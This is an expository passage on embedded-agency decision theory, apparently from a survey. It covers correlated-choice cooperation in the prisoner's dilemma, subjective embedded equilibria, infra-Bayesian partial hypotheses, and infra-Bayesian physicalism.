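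This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q, \qquad \text{defect: } q + 5(1-q) = 5-4q .$$

Cooperation is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. An agent facing an exact copy cooperates and gets 3. Under causal decision theory, both copies defect because neither's choice affects the other's, and each gets 1.

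Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. To provide that grain of truth, they prove that a Reflective Universal Inductor exists. This is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and it is an alternative to reflective oracles.

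The equilibrium is subjective, so it can rest on a false belief. If the agent plays against a machine that always cooperates, but believes that the machine mirrors its choices, the agent will cooperate forever. It gets 3 per round and correctly predicts what will happen, but like AIXI with an untried lever, it never finds out that it would get 5 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to get an equilibrium based on the true correlations.

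These agents can represent themselves, but they are still idealised reasoners over all computable universes, and their histories alternate actions and percepts in fixed positions. The objection that a real agent is smaller than its world still applies.

### Hypotheses with gaps

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, starts from that criticism. If an agent can't represent any complete hypothesis about its world, it can use incomplete ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, like the credal sets that represent ignorance about missing probability. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

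For example, a hypothesis may be that every second bit is a 0, with no claim about the others. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the other bits too, and the process that generates them may not be among its hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian doesn't have to assign them probabilities. If it can earn 0.6 by betting on a predictable bit or 1 by correctly guessing an unpredictable one, it takes the 0.6, because guessing by coin toss guarantees only 0.5 on average. The rule that defeated the joint predictor, "the reward equals the action", is also easy to state in this form, since it needs no assumption about where the actions come from.

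The theory assumes that at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true. It aims to guarantee that the agent eventually does about as well as the true hypothesis allows in the worst case. This guarantee is weak for hypotheses that rule out little, and the agent can then be as timid as other pessimistic agents. The agent also cannot learn every class of hypotheses, because the traps that prevent a guarantee for AIXI prevent one here too.

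Partial hypotheses don't by themselves remove the fixed channels. Orseau and Ring went furthest toward removing them in 2012, by treating the agent as only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The anvil then overwrites those bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

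Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) keeps more structure, with hypotheses about both the physical world and the results of computations. The agent locates itself by looking for where its own program runs. Its utility depends on which computations the universe carries out, so the theory can represent the anvil as an event that stops the agent's program. In the theory's original form, however, running an additional computation can never lower the agent's utility, so the agent cannot prefer that a simulation of someone's suffering not take place.
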